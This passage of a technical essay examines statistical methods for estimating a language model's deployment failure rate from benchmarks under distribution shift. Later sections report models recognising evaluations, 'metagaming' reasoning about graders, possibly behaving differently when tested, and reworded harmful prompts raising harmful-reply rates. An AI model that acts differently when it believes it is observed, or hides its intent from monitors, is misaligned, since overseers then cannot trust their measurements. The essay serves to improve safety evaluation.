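If the detector flags only 4% of successes, the flagged share is 4.86% and the formula gives −0.16%, which DFM replaces with 0%. A one-point change in the false-alarm rate therefore either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. To keep the bias below 0.1 points, the false-alarm rate in deployment would have to be between 4.91% and 5.09%. The detection rate matters far less, because only 1% of transcripts are failures. If the detector caught 80% of failures instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.88%.

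Collecting more data doesn't help with any of this. With unlimited transcripts and an unlimited benchmark, the company would still estimate 2.2%, with a standard error of zero.

### Departures along the line and away from it

Richer features reduce the error from some departures. For two classes, DFM projects the deployment average onto the line through the benchmark's two class averages. If failures or successes look different in deployment, the deployment average moves, but only the component of that movement along the line changes the estimate.

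The earlier example with two features, the detector's verdict and user complaints, shows both. DFM estimated a failure rate of 1.35% when complaints were more common than expected. It would give this estimate at a true failure rate of 1% if complaints after successes rose from 2% to about 2.8% and the detector's error rates stayed the same. Most of that change is at right angles to the line, because the line runs mainly in the direction of the detector's verdict. The rest is along the line and causes the bias of 0.35 percentage points.

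Dussap and colleagues turn this picture into their Theorem 2, which has the same conditions as Theorem 1 except that it drops label shift. Let Q_i be the distribution of class i in deployment, which may now differ from P_i. With more than two classes, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space through the class averages replaces the line. Write Π for projection onto it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

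‖α̂ − α*‖ ≤ (1/√Δmin) · (3ε_n + ε_m + √(2ε_n·d) + B).

- ε_n and ε_m are sampling errors, which shrink like 1/√(min n_i) and 1/√m.
- d is the distance from the deployment average Φ(Q) to the nearest blend of the class averages.
- B is the largest value of ‖Φ(P_i) − ΠΦ(Q_i)‖ over the classes. It measures how far a class has moved along the line.

B doesn't depend on the sample sizes, so more data doesn't reduce this bias. The term containing d goes to zero as the labelled benchmark grows, however large d is.

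The proof follows the one for Theorem 1 but adds an intermediate point, the exact blend nearest to the exact deployment average. The distance from this point to the blend with the true proportions is at most ‖Σα*_i(Φ(P_i) − ΠΦ(Q_i))‖, since projecting never moves two points further apart. The distance from this point to the estimated blend comes only from sampling error. Part of that error arises because the company has slightly misplaced the line, which causes more error when the deployment average is far from the line, so the bound includes a term that combines ε_n with d.

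That term shrinks only as the fourth root of the benchmark's size, so halving it would take 16 times as many labels. This rate is too pessimistic for two classes. The projection formula shows that h, the part of Φ(Q) at right angles to the line, adds an error of ⟨h, η_F − η_S⟩/‖Φ̂_F − Φ̂_S‖², where Φ̂_F and Φ̂_S are the class averages in the benchmark sample and η_F and η_S are their sampling errors. This error shrinks at the usual square-root rate.

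The permanent term is also looser than it needs to be, because the proof obtains the weighted sum Σα*_i(Φ(P_i) − ΠΦ(Q_i)) and then replaces it with the largest single term, dropping the weights α*_i. This makes little difference when the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, where the bound on the bias is 1.18 points and the actual bias is 1.16. When the detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, however, the bound is 11.8 points and the actual bias is 0.12, so the bound should keep the weights when failures are rare.

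### Why a classifier's verdicts absorb nothing

Black-box shift estimation has no directions at right angles to the line. Its feature vector has one entry per class, and the entries sum to one. The class averages are c independent points in a space of dimension c − 1, so every possible deployment average is some combination of them. Any change in how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake directly affects the estimate, so Dussap and colleagues expect no particular robustness from the method.

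An estimator that uses only a classifier's score is unaffected by changes that the classifier ignores. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) proves that such estimators converge to the right answer under a weaker condition than label shift: the score must keep the same distribution within each class, but the rest of the transcript can change freely. If users start writing in a different style and the classifier's error rates stay the same, the company's estimate is still right. A kernel applied to the whole text would register the new style, and part of that change might be mistaken for a change in the failure rate. Adding features can therefore help the method account for more kinds of change, but it also makes the estimate sensitive to changes that would not affect a simple classifier.

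### A class that the benchmark lacks

Dussap and colleagues pay most attention to one kind of departure, contamination. The known classes keep their distributions, but a share α*₀ of deployment comes from a new class with an unknown distribution Q₀:

Q = α*₁P₁ + … + α*_cP_c + α*₀Q₀.

Ordinary DFM handles a new class badly because it forces the estimated proportions of the known classes to add up to 100%. Suppose 1% of transcripts are familiar failures, 97% are familiar successes and 2% resemble neither. If the feature vector of the new class is at right angles to both known class averages, and those averages have the same length, ordinary DFM splits the new 2% equally between the two known classes. The estimated failure rate is then 2%, twice the share of familiar failures.

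The soft version of DFM requires only that the proportions add up to *at most* one. This is equivalent to adding a dummy class whose average feature vector is zero. In the example, soft DFM returns 1% failures and 97% successes and leaves 2% unassigned. Until the company finds out how many of the unassigned transcripts are failures, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%.

Corollary 1 gives the error bound for the soft version:

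‖α̂ − α*‖ ≤ (1/√λmin) · (3ε_n + ε_m + √(2α*₀·ε_n·‖Φ(Q₀)‖) + ‖ΠΦ(Q₀)‖).

Here λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the uncentred class averages. Π now projects onto the space of all combinations of the class averages, whether or not the weights add up to one. The last term is the permanent bias. As printed, it doesn't depend on α*₀, so it would be the same for one odd transcript in a million as for 300,000. This again comes from the step that replaces a weighted sum with its largest term. Only the dummy class contributes to the sum, with weight α*₀, so the proof supports a bias term of α*₀·‖ΠΦ(Q₀)‖, which is fifty times smaller for the 2% in the example.

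The kernel determines how large ‖ΠΦ(Q₀)‖ is. With a Gaussian kernel, the inner product of Φ(Q₀) and Φ(P_i) is the average similarity between a new item and an item of class i. If the new items are many bandwidths away from all the known classes, these similarities are close to zero and so is the bias. The energy kernel, k(x, y) = ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖, doesn't have this property because it can be large for items that are far apart.

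A narrow enough bandwidth can make a new class look distant, but it also makes items of the same class look dissimilar. This shortens the class averages and shrinks λmin, so the bound grows because of sampling error.

### Experiments with contamination

Dussap and colleagues tested four methods: ordinary and soft DFM with a Gaussian kernel, soft DFM with the energy kernel, and a soft version of black-box shift estimation. In the first set of experiments, the source consisted of five Gaussian clusters in 2 to 10 dimensions. The target had 10,000 points from those clusters plus contamination, which ranged from none to 30%. They ran each combination of dimension and contamination level 20 times with different clusters, and tried three kinds of contamination:

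- **Background noise**, spread evenly over the range of the data. All four methods coped well, with an error of about 0.1 at worst, and soft DFM with the Gaussian kernel was clearly the best.
- **A new cluster far from the others.** Soft DFM with the Gaussian kernel again did much better than the other three.
- **A new cluster in the middle of the others.** The Gaussian kernel lost its protection, because the new points were similar to points from the known clusters.

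Without contamination, all the methods gave excellent results, so the soft version cost nothing when it wasn't needed.

The other experiments used blood samples in which experts had sorted immune cells into ten types from measurements of seven markers. Seven laboratories each analysed samples from three patients. Because results varied a lot between laboratories, the experimenters used one patient as the source and other patients from the same laboratory as targets. They removed one cell type at a time from the source but left it in the target. The missing type made up between 1.2% and 24.1% of the cells. Soft DFM with the Gaussian kernel was again the most robust, and its advantage grew with the share of the missing type.

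An evaluator of language models should expect less protection than this. Immune cells form fairly distinct groups in the seven measurements that the methods used, and experts could tell the types apart from those same measurements. A new kind of failure that differs from a success by one wrong number is more like the new cluster in the middle.

### Maximum likelihood under contamination

Maximum likelihood has its own robustness guarantee. Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, a revision of *Robust Label Shift Quantification*, studies a family of robust methods called ρ-estimators. Maximum likelihood compares two candidate class mixes by adding up, over all transcripts, the logarithm of the ratio of each transcript's probabilities under the two mixes. A single transcript that is nearly impossible under one candidate can then outweigh thousands of others.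 A ρ-estimator replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of any one transcript.

Lecestre shows that for estimating class proportions, the maximum-likelihood answer is itself a ρ-estimator whenever it exists. This happens because the possible mixes form a convex set. The robustness results therefore cover ordinary maximum likelihood too. If the class distributions are known exactly, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

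K · ‖α̂ − α*‖₁² ≤ α*₀ + (c log(m/c) + ξ)/m,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute errors, α* now means the proportions among the known classes only, and K depends on how distinct those classes are. The new class can look like anything at all, and only its share matters.

However, the bound limits the *squared* error, so the error may grow like √α*₀. Contamination of 1% could cause an error proportional to 10%. Lecestre treats contamination as harmless when α*₀ is small compared with c log(m/c)/m, which for the company's two classes and million transcripts corresponds to about 26 transcripts. The constants are also so large that, even with no contamination and classes that never overlap, the bound on the sum of absolute errors is about 30, although that sum can never exceed 2. The result therefore describes how the error scales but is too loose to supply an error bar.

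Lecestre contrasts this guarantee with Corollary 1, which, as printed, protects against only a specific type of contamination. With the missing factor restored, the permanent bias of soft DFM is at most α*₀C/√λmin for any type of contamination. When α*₀ is small, a bound proportional to α*₀ is better than one proportional to √α*₀.

Neither guarantee covers a large change within the known classes. In experiments by González and colleagues, every method they tested got markedly worse when the distributions within classes changed. The maximum-likelihood method, which had been among the best under label shift, became unstable under what they call local covariate shift, where each class contains several hidden subclasses whose proportions change. The failures, for example, might include jailbreaks and botched calculations.

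### What unlabelled data can reveal

A change at right angles to the line shows up in the distance that remains between the deployment average and the best blend of class averages DFM can find. Lipton and colleagues suggest using this distance to check for label shift. If the label shift assumption is roughly right, the distance should be about as large as sampling error would produce.

Working out how large that is takes some care, because DFM has already chosen the proportions that make the distance as small as possible. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (2021) deals with this problem for MMD tests in general by using a parametric bootstrap, which repeats the fitting step on simulated data. Adapted to the company's case, it would work like this:

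1. Run DFM and record α̂ and the leftover distance.
2. Simulate a world in which label shift holds. Draw a new benchmark from the old one, with replacement, and a new set of deployment transcripts by drawing benchmark failures and successes in the proportions α̂.
3. Run DFM again on the simulated data and record the leftover distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, reject label shift.

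Skipping the refit in step 3 would make the simulated distances too large, so the test would miss real violations. Skipping the new benchmark in step 2 would make the distances too small, because nearly all the sampling error comes from the company's 2,000 labelled items rather than its million transcripts.

The size of the benchmark also limits which changes the test can detect. In the example where complaints after successes rose to 2.8%, the leftover distance is 0.0073. With 1,000 labelled successes, and assuming that flags and complaints are independent among successes, sampling error alone would produce a distance at least this large about 13% of the time, so the test wouldn't reject label shift. The company would need about 3,500 labelled successes to have an 80% chance of detecting this change.

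Vaz and colleagues propose a related test that uses the whole distribution of a classifier's score. It checks whether the scores in deployment could come from any mixture of the benchmark's failure scores and success scores. The test has some power if the score is a number between 0 and 1, but almost none if the score is a yes or a no, because any flagged share between 5% and 90% is a possible mixture. The company's flagged share of 6.84% is within that range, so the test would not alert it to a problem.

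Some tests with similar names check whether the class proportions have changed, and they assume label shift rather than testing for it. Lipton and colleagues also have a test of this kind, which compares a classifier's outputs on source and target data. On handwritten digits, it detected changes more reliably than a kernel test on the raw images. But the company already knows that its proportions have changed, because it chose a benchmark in which half the transcripts are failures. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) makes explicit that a change in the inputs proves a change in the class proportions only if the distribution of features within each class is fixed.

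Tests on raw, high-dimensional features have little power, so Lipton and colleagues prefer to test a classifier's outputs. But if the company reduces each transcript to a verdict, it discards the information that could reveal a violation of label shift.

Another approach is to estimate the probability that each of the model's answers is correct. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, train a second model to do this for a classifier, using signals such as the classifier's confidence. They then compare the average estimate on labelled test data with the average on a user's unlabelled data. The filter declares the classifier suitable only if a statistical test rules out a drop in accuracy larger than a chosen margin. On satellite images, it detected every drop of more than 3 percentage points. It works only if the estimated probabilities are as accurate on the user's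 data as on the test data, and Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible to ensure without assumptions about the shift. They recommend ongoing quality checks and a wider margin. Even a 3-point margin is too wide for measuring a failure rate of 1%.

### Violations that leave no trace

Some violations can't be detected from unlabelled data by any method. Suppose label shift holds except that 1% of deployment successes look exactly like benchmark failures. In symbols, the failures have distribution P_F and the successes have distribution 0.99P_S + 0.01P_F. The deployment data then have the distribution

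Q = 0.01·P_F + 0.99·(0.99·P_S + 0.01·P_F) = 0.0199·P_F + 0.9801·P_S.

Deployment would look exactly like this if label shift held and the failure rate were 1.99%. With enough data, DFM fits perfectly and returns 1.99%, about twice the true rate. The leftover distance goes to zero for every kernel.

No test that uses only the benchmark and unlabelled transcripts can do better. Its data have the same distribution in both worlds, so it rejects label shift equally often in both. If its false alarm rate is at most 5% when label shift holds, it detects this violation at most 5% of the time.

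The method can also underestimate the failure rate, which is worse for safety. If the true rate is 1% but half of the deployment failures look exactly like benchmark successes, then Q = 0.005·P_F + 0.995·P_S. The fit is again perfect, and the company reports a rate of 0.5%.

Without an assumption about the type of shift, the unlabelled data are compatible with every failure rate from 0% to 100%. Deployment failures and successes could both have the distribution Q, and their mixture would then be Q whatever the failure rate. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this result for classifiers. If the classifier can be any function, its accuracy on the target can be estimated only when the assumed type of shift, the labelled source data and the target inputs together determine the probability of each label given the input. Label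 shift and covariate shift both meet this condition.

### What a few target labels add

Graded deployment transcripts allow a direct test of label shift. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, 2022) provide one that uses labelled items from both the source and the target. They train one classifier to guess which dataset an item came from using its features and label, and another to guess from the label alone. How much better the first classifier tells the datasets apart measures how much the features have changed within each class.

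To test whether that difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the "source" and "target" tags among items with the same label and recompute it. If label shift holds, features within a class have the same distribution in source and target, so the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size. When target labels are scarce, they suggest first training a classifier on the unlabelled features and using its score in place of the full features.

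Such a test would require the company to label a lot of data, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the company would need about 8,100 graded successes from the benchmark and as many from deployment. With its present 1,000 benchmark successes, the chance is only about 30%, even with unlimited deployment labels. If the company graded 8,200 random deployment transcripts, it could count the failures and estimate the failure rate directly, with a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, so it would no longer need the correction that the test was meant to check.

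Grading only flagged transcripts takes much less work. If label shift held and the failure rate were 2.2%, then 28% of the flagged transcripts in deployment would be failures. The actual share is 13%, because most of the extra flags are false alarms. Suppose the company grades 100 flagged transcripts and finds 13 failures. Multiplying 13% by the flagged share of 6.84% and dividing by the detection rate of 90% gives a failure rate of 1.0%, with a standard error of about 0.26 points. This calculation doesn't use the benchmark's false-alarm rate. It still assumes that the detection rate is the same in deployment, but an error in that rate affects the estimate much less than an error in the false-alarm rate would.

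A company that grades transcripts one at a time may want to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives a test that does. The company must fix its correction in advance. For each graded transcript, it then divides the probability the corrected model gave the actual grade by the probability the uncorrected model gave it, and keeps a running product of these ratios. If the uncorrected model is right, each ratio averages one, so the product doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the product then has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the company looks. If it does exceed 20, the company can stop and accept that the correction is better than no correction.

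In Choi's simulations, the test had a nominal false-alarm limit of 5% and raised a false alarm in 3.25% of runs of 200 observations. It detected a shift within 50 observations 96% of the time, compared with 99% for a conventional test designed for exactly 50 observations.

Choi warns that passing the test supports the direction of a correction but not its exact size. Suppose the company tests its estimated failure rate of 2.2% when the true rate is 1%. The test compares this estimate with the uncorrected benchmark, in which half the transcripts are failures. Because 2.2% is much closer to the true rate than 50% is, the test would confirm the wrong estimate after roughly 13 graded transcripts.

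Comparing two specific failure rates is more useful. The same inequality holds for any two predictions fixed in advance, even if the company chooses which transcripts to grade. The company could test the claim of 2.2% against an alternative of 1%, perhaps last month's figure. If it graded only flagged transcripts, it would reject 2.2% after grading about 46 on average.

A rejection wouldn't prove that the label shift assumption had failed, because the predictions depend on error rates that the company estimated from 1,000 transcripts per class, and those estimates could be off. Choi found that this kind of mistake can cause many false alarms. The false alarm rate rose to 36% when the uncorrected model understated the variance of outcomes by a factor of two, and to 91% when it did so by a factor of four. But the company would have good reason to distrust its estimated failure rate whether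 the rejection came from a change in the successes or from sampling error in the benchmark.

Flagged transcripts are little help in finding failures that look like successes. If half of the deployment failures look like this, the calculation from flagged transcripts gives about 0.5%, the same wrong answer as DFM. Most of the missing failures are among the unflagged transcripts, where about one in 180 is a failure, so the company would have to grade about 540 of those to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

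## How language-model benchmarks and real use differ

An evaluator can't confirm label shift or covariate shift from unlabelled data, so they need other evidence about how benchmark prompts differ from real conversations. Most of that evidence counts against label shift. Covariate shift is more plausible in principle, because a fixed model's reply depends only on its complete input and chance. But matching methods compare features of the input, and nearly every difference below involves something those features could leave out.

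### Hard prompts and reworded prompts

When the classes are kinds of request, label shift requires a benchmark's self-harm prompts to resemble self-harm conversations in deployment. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations are unlikely to meet this requirement, because they consist of real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

Williams and colleagues list failure rates on these prompts beside failure rates in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 failed on 1.3% of the hard self-harm prompts, while 3.7 of every 100,000 of its ChatGPT replies (0.0037%) were self-harm failures. The ChatGPT rate is lower partly because most conversations have nothing to do with self-harm. If GPT-5.4 also failed in 1.3% of self-harm conversations in deployment, those conversations would make up 0.0037% / 1.3% = 0.28% of traffic. The same division for another model should give roughly the same share, since the share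 depends only on what users ask.

| Share of traffic that would reconcile the two rates | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| Self-harm | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| Hate | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.85% | 0.68% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.17% | none |

The shares for violence are fairly stable, but the share for hate rises almost ninefold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Users may have changed what they asked about, and chance affects both rates, but such a large change makes it doubtful that the hard prompts represent ordinary conversations. The last row has no value for GPT-5.4 because the model's failure rate on the hard prompts was 0.0%, although 11.4 per 100,000 of its ChatGPT replies were failures of this kind. For extremism, all four models failed on 0.0% of the hard prompts but on between 0.1 and 4.6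 per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT. Multiplying those benchmark rates by any share of traffic would have predicted no failures.

Choosing hard prompts usually raises the estimate, because the model then fails more often on the benchmark than in ordinary conversations with the same kind of request. The estimate can also be too low, as it was for extremism. Prompts that made an old model fail aren't necessarily the ones that make a new model fail.

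Selecting harder prompts for a benchmark doesn't violate the covariate shift assumption if x is the complete prompt and the evaluator grades fresh replies from the new model. But if the features don't record what makes a prompt hard, the benchmark will contain the harder prompts among those with the same features, and item weights can't correct for that.

The features may need to be very fine. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a request matters. They took 309 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and had the language model Grok-3 paraphrase each one 25 times without trying to trick anyone. For each wording they estimated the probability of a harmful reply. Because harmful replies can be very rare, they sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighted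 each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. (This is the same density-ratio weighting that covariate shift calls for, applied to replies instead of prompts.)

Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances. That was the worst of 25 rewrites, but even if the other 24 never produced a harmful answer, the average over all 25 would be 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the probability for the original wording. On the same query, the worst rewrites raised the probability to 19% for Phi-4 and 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. These are small open models, and frontier models may be less sensitive to wording.

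Two sentences that mean nearly the same thing usually get similar vectors, so a kernel would treat these wordings as almost interchangeable. If their vectors were a tenth of a bandwidth apart, the function r would need a norm of at least 2.8, about fourteen times its norm in the three-request example. The direction of the resulting error is hard to guess because it depends on whether the benchmark's wordings are riskier than those of users.

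Angell and colleagues also found that estimates from a random 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% well. So estimates can predict risk on unseen prompts when both sets have the same mix of wordings, as they do in a random split. Prompts hand-picked for a benchmark may have a different mix from those in real use.

Their results also suggest a more direct violation of the covariate shift assumption. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the 313 original queries. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts. The 74% is not a failure rate, since most attempts on a query could be harmless. If a developer runs the benchmark with the first setting and deploys the model with the second, the same prompt has a different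 chance of failure in deployment. Prompts that usually get a refusal will count as perfectly safe, so the estimate will be too low for them, and no weighting of the prompts can correct it.

### Prompts that look like tests

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell evaluations from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked which were evaluations. The copies labelled 5.38% of production conversations as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations. These groups included alignment tests, coding tasks and mathematics questions, some public and some private. Much of the evidence was in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the mislabelled production conversations came from users trying out the model or asking for help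 with schoolwork.

This result shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not that it noticed during the task or behaved differently as a result. Two other measurements come closer to showing this. A monitor that read GPT-5.2's written reasoning found explicit mentions of being in an alignment evaluation in 1.2% of samples in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% in production. Reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model, which the researchers call metagaming, appeared in 62% and 76% of samples in those groups, compared with 0.12% in production. Monitors also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments, but these judgements don't measure a change in the failure rate.

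Newer models appear to think about testing even more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model that considers this question may not conclude that it is being tested, and even if it does, it may not act differently. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

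If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the same request can have a different chance of failure in the benchmark than in deployment. Suppose the model fails half as often when it recognises a test, recognises every benchmark prompt as one, and mistakes 5.38% of deployment requests for tests. If the deployment failure rate is 1%, a benchmark reweighted to match the deployment mix of requests would give an estimate of about 0.51%. The estimate could also be too high, because a model that treats a scenario as fictional might take a risk that it would avoid with a real person.

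Covariate shift can technically hold even if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The model can detect a test only from its input, so two identical inputs still have the same chance of failure. The assumption fails, however, if the evaluator uses features that describe the request but omit the cues that reveal a test. Including those cues preserves the assumption, but then the benchmark contains almost nothing that resembles deployment.

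Test cues also violate the label-shift assumption when the classes are failure and success. Suppose a benchmark's failures come mostly from elaborate alignment scenarios and its successes from plain questions. Deployment conversations look more like the plain questions, so class matching will tend to underestimate the failure rate. The company with 1,000 graded failures and 1,000 graded successes from its own chat logs avoids this problem because every transcript in its benchmark came from a real user.

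### Variables that the features leave out

In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) give a formula for the bias that arises when the evaluator sees only some features h(x) of the text. They assume that covariate shift holds given everything relevant, which includes the full text and possibly facts outside it, such as who wrote it.

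As before, let β be the ideal weight of an item and r its chance of failure, both given everything relevant. Let β_h and r_h be the versions that depend on the features alone. Each is the average of β or r over benchmark items with the same features. The true failure rate is E_P[βr], while an evaluator with unlimited data gets E_P[β_h r_h]. Subtracting one from the other gives

true rate − estimate = E_P[(β − β_h)(r − r_h)].

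The right-hand side is positive, and the estimate is too low, when a factor the features miss makes failure more likely and is more common in deployment than in the benchmark. If such a factor is more common in the benchmark, the estimate is too high.

Writing this average as a correlation times two standard deviations leads to the bound

|true rate − estimate| ≤ |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

- σ² is the mean squared error from predicting a benchmark item's grade using its features.
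- ν² is the average of β_h² over the benchmark. Dividing the number of items by ν² gives the effective sample size.
- C_Y² is the fraction of σ² that the missing information would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which the missing information would increase the average squared weight.
- ρ is the correlation between β − β_h and r − r_h. (The paper defines it as the squared correlation, which would make the bound too small.)

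The evaluator can estimate σ and ν from the graded benchmark and the unlabelled deployment prompts, but not the other three.

Leaving out a small amount of information can cause a large bias, as it did for the earlier evaluator who grouped jailbreak attempts and tool tasks together as "something else". There, σ is 0.26 and ν is 1.41. Knowing which of the two kinds a request was would explain only 8% of σ² and raise the average squared weight by only 2.5%. But the correlation is −1, because jailbreak attempts fail more often and are overrepresented in the benchmark. The bound on the bias is then 0.284 × 0.157 × 0.26 × 1.41 = 1.6 percentage points, which equals the gap between the estimate of 2.6% and the true 0.98%. To be sure of a bias below 0.1 points, the evaluator would need to know that |ρ|C_YC_D was less than about 0.003.

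Lin and colleagues suggest gauging plausible values by dropping some known features and seeing how much difference this makes. This is a reasonable guide if the unknown variables are about as important as the known ones, which the data can't guarantee.

They tested the idea on competition mathematics. The source was MATH, a set of problems that they expected GPT-4.1 to have seen in training. The targets were two modified versions, one that kept the logic of each problem and one that changed it. A standard adjustment, which combined item weights with a prediction of the loss, underestimated GPT-4.1's loss on both targets, and by more when the logic had changed. Adding the bound to the adjusted loss gives a worst-case loss, which reached the true loss when the assumed strength of the missing variables was large enough. But the researchers needed the target labels to find that strength, and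 an evaluator with only unlabelled transcripts would have to guess it.

A deployed model's reply may depend on the developer's system prompt, stored memories from earlier chats, uploaded files and the results of tool calls, as well as the user's prompt. For a request such as "fix this", the evaluator needs to know what the user attached to judge how likely the model is to fail.

### Changes across users and time

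A benchmark can also stop representing real use when prompts change over time or come from different users or regions. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts and tested them on 57,600 others. Using real data, they built 192 comparisons in which the test prompts came from a later time, a different user group or a different region than the training prompts. Even moderate shifts were associated with large drops in performance, and the average loss was 73%. The drops were especially common across user groups and regions. Over time, performance fell more where the prompts had changed more.

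Those figures probably overstate the risk for a frontier model, which trains on much broader data than models built for one population. They are still evidence against assuming label shift between kinds of request, because a "coding" prompt from one group of users may be much harder for the model than one from another. An evaluator who applies the failure rate from the easier prompts to the harder ones will underestimate how often the model fails. The figures are not evidence against assuming covariate shift, since new weights could in principle correct for a change in the prompts alone.

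The best evidence on drift in frontier models comes from Williams and colleagues, who tracked weekly misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT. For the median category, the rate varied more within the life of one model than it changed from one model to the next. In the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. They caution that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the same periods, so the variation can't be attributed with certainty to changes in user behaviour alone.

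How to correct the estimate depends on why real use differs from the benchmark. If users start asking for different things, the evaluator can compute new weights from recent prompts and keep the old grades, provided the benchmark covers the new requests. If the developer rewrites the system prompt, the old grades are for responses the model gave under the previous one, and the estimate can be too high or too low until someone runs the benchmark again with the new prompt.

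### Grading errors that depend on the item

A failure rate defined by a fixed grading rule includes the grader's mistakes. These mistakes don't bias the estimate of that rate as long as they are equally common in the benchmark and in real use for items with the same features. Evidence on how language models grade gives reason to doubt that they are.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompt conditions, for 52,500 judgments in all. Repeated judgments of the same item were strongly correlated, so ten of them carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments on the subset with about equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A common statistical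 model treats the judgments as independent, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings.

A grader that gets an item wrong tends to get it wrong again. Its error rate is an average over the items it grades, so a different mix of items can change the rate. Zhang and Martinez worked only with benchmark items, so they didn't measure how the rate differs in real use, but deployment conversations are longer and messier than benchmark questions, and their failures may be subtler.

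The corrected estimate is too low if the grader misses more failures in deployment than on the benchmark, and too high if it raises more false alarms. When the failure is rare, a small increase in the false-alarm rate is enough to double the estimate, as happened with the company's detector.

The grader may also have less information in deployment. The graders in that experiment could compare each response with a reference answer, but users' questions don't come with one. A grader might therefore accept wrong answers that it would have rejected on the benchmark, and the measured failure rate would be lower in deployment even if the model made just as many mistakes. Williams and colleagues warn of a related problem with deception, which their graders often detect from the model's written reasoning. If a future model's reasoning reveals less of its intent, the graders will miss more deception.

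### Richer features and finer classes

A defender of reweighting can answer that most of these problems come from crude descriptions, which a modern language model can greatly improve. Features could record a prompt's difficulty, its exact phrasing or whether it looks like a test, and an evaluator could split "self-harm" into a dozen narrower classes.

This works well when the benchmark contains enough prompts of each kind of request. In the three-request example, separating jailbreak attempts from tool tasks removes the entire 1.6-point bias. It raises ν² only from 1.98 to 2.03, which reduces the effective size of a 600-prompt benchmark from 303 to 296.

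Test cues are much harder to correct for by reweighting. If a detector read only prompts and had the same flag rates that GPT-5.2 had on full transcripts (98.9% in the benchmark and 5.38% in deployment), only 11 of 1,000 benchmark prompts would look like real use. To match deployment, each of the 11 would need a weight of 86 and each of the other 989 a weight of 0.05, giving an effective sample size of 12. If the model failed on 1% of prompts like these 11, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no failures among them. For a benchmark where the detector flagged every prompt, no weights could match deployment.

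The mathematics experiment gives the reply some support. Lin and colleagues compared features from simple word lists, older language models and GPT-4.1. When the modified problems kept their original logic, the variables left out by each set of features were about equally strong. When the logic changed, GPT-4.1's features appeared to leave out the least. Most of the others gave a ν² close to 1, meaning they showed almost no difference between the two sets of problems, while GPT-4.1's ν² was much larger. The better features therefore revealed a real difference that the weaker ones had missed, but they also made the weights more unequal.

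Some information isn't in the text. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues used sentences that readers had rated as positive or negative, and made the source and target differ in what the writers had intended to express. Their results suggested that the missing variables had a strong effect. A better text representation might recover some hints of a writer's intention, but not information the writer left out.

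Using finer classes has the same limit as using finer features. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 self-harm prompts, of which 950 are hard, with a 5% failure rate, and 50 are ordinary, with a 0.05% failure rate. In deployment, only 2% of self-harm conversations are hard. An evaluator who treats all self-harm prompts as one class applies a failure rate of 4.75%, although the true rate in deployment is 0.15%. Splitting the class removes this bias but leaves an equally large uncertainty, because the 50 ordinary prompts will almost certainly produce no failures, and zero failures in 50 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to 5.8%. If hard and ordinary prompts have similar features, the classes are also poorly separated, and the method may not estimate the 2% accurately.

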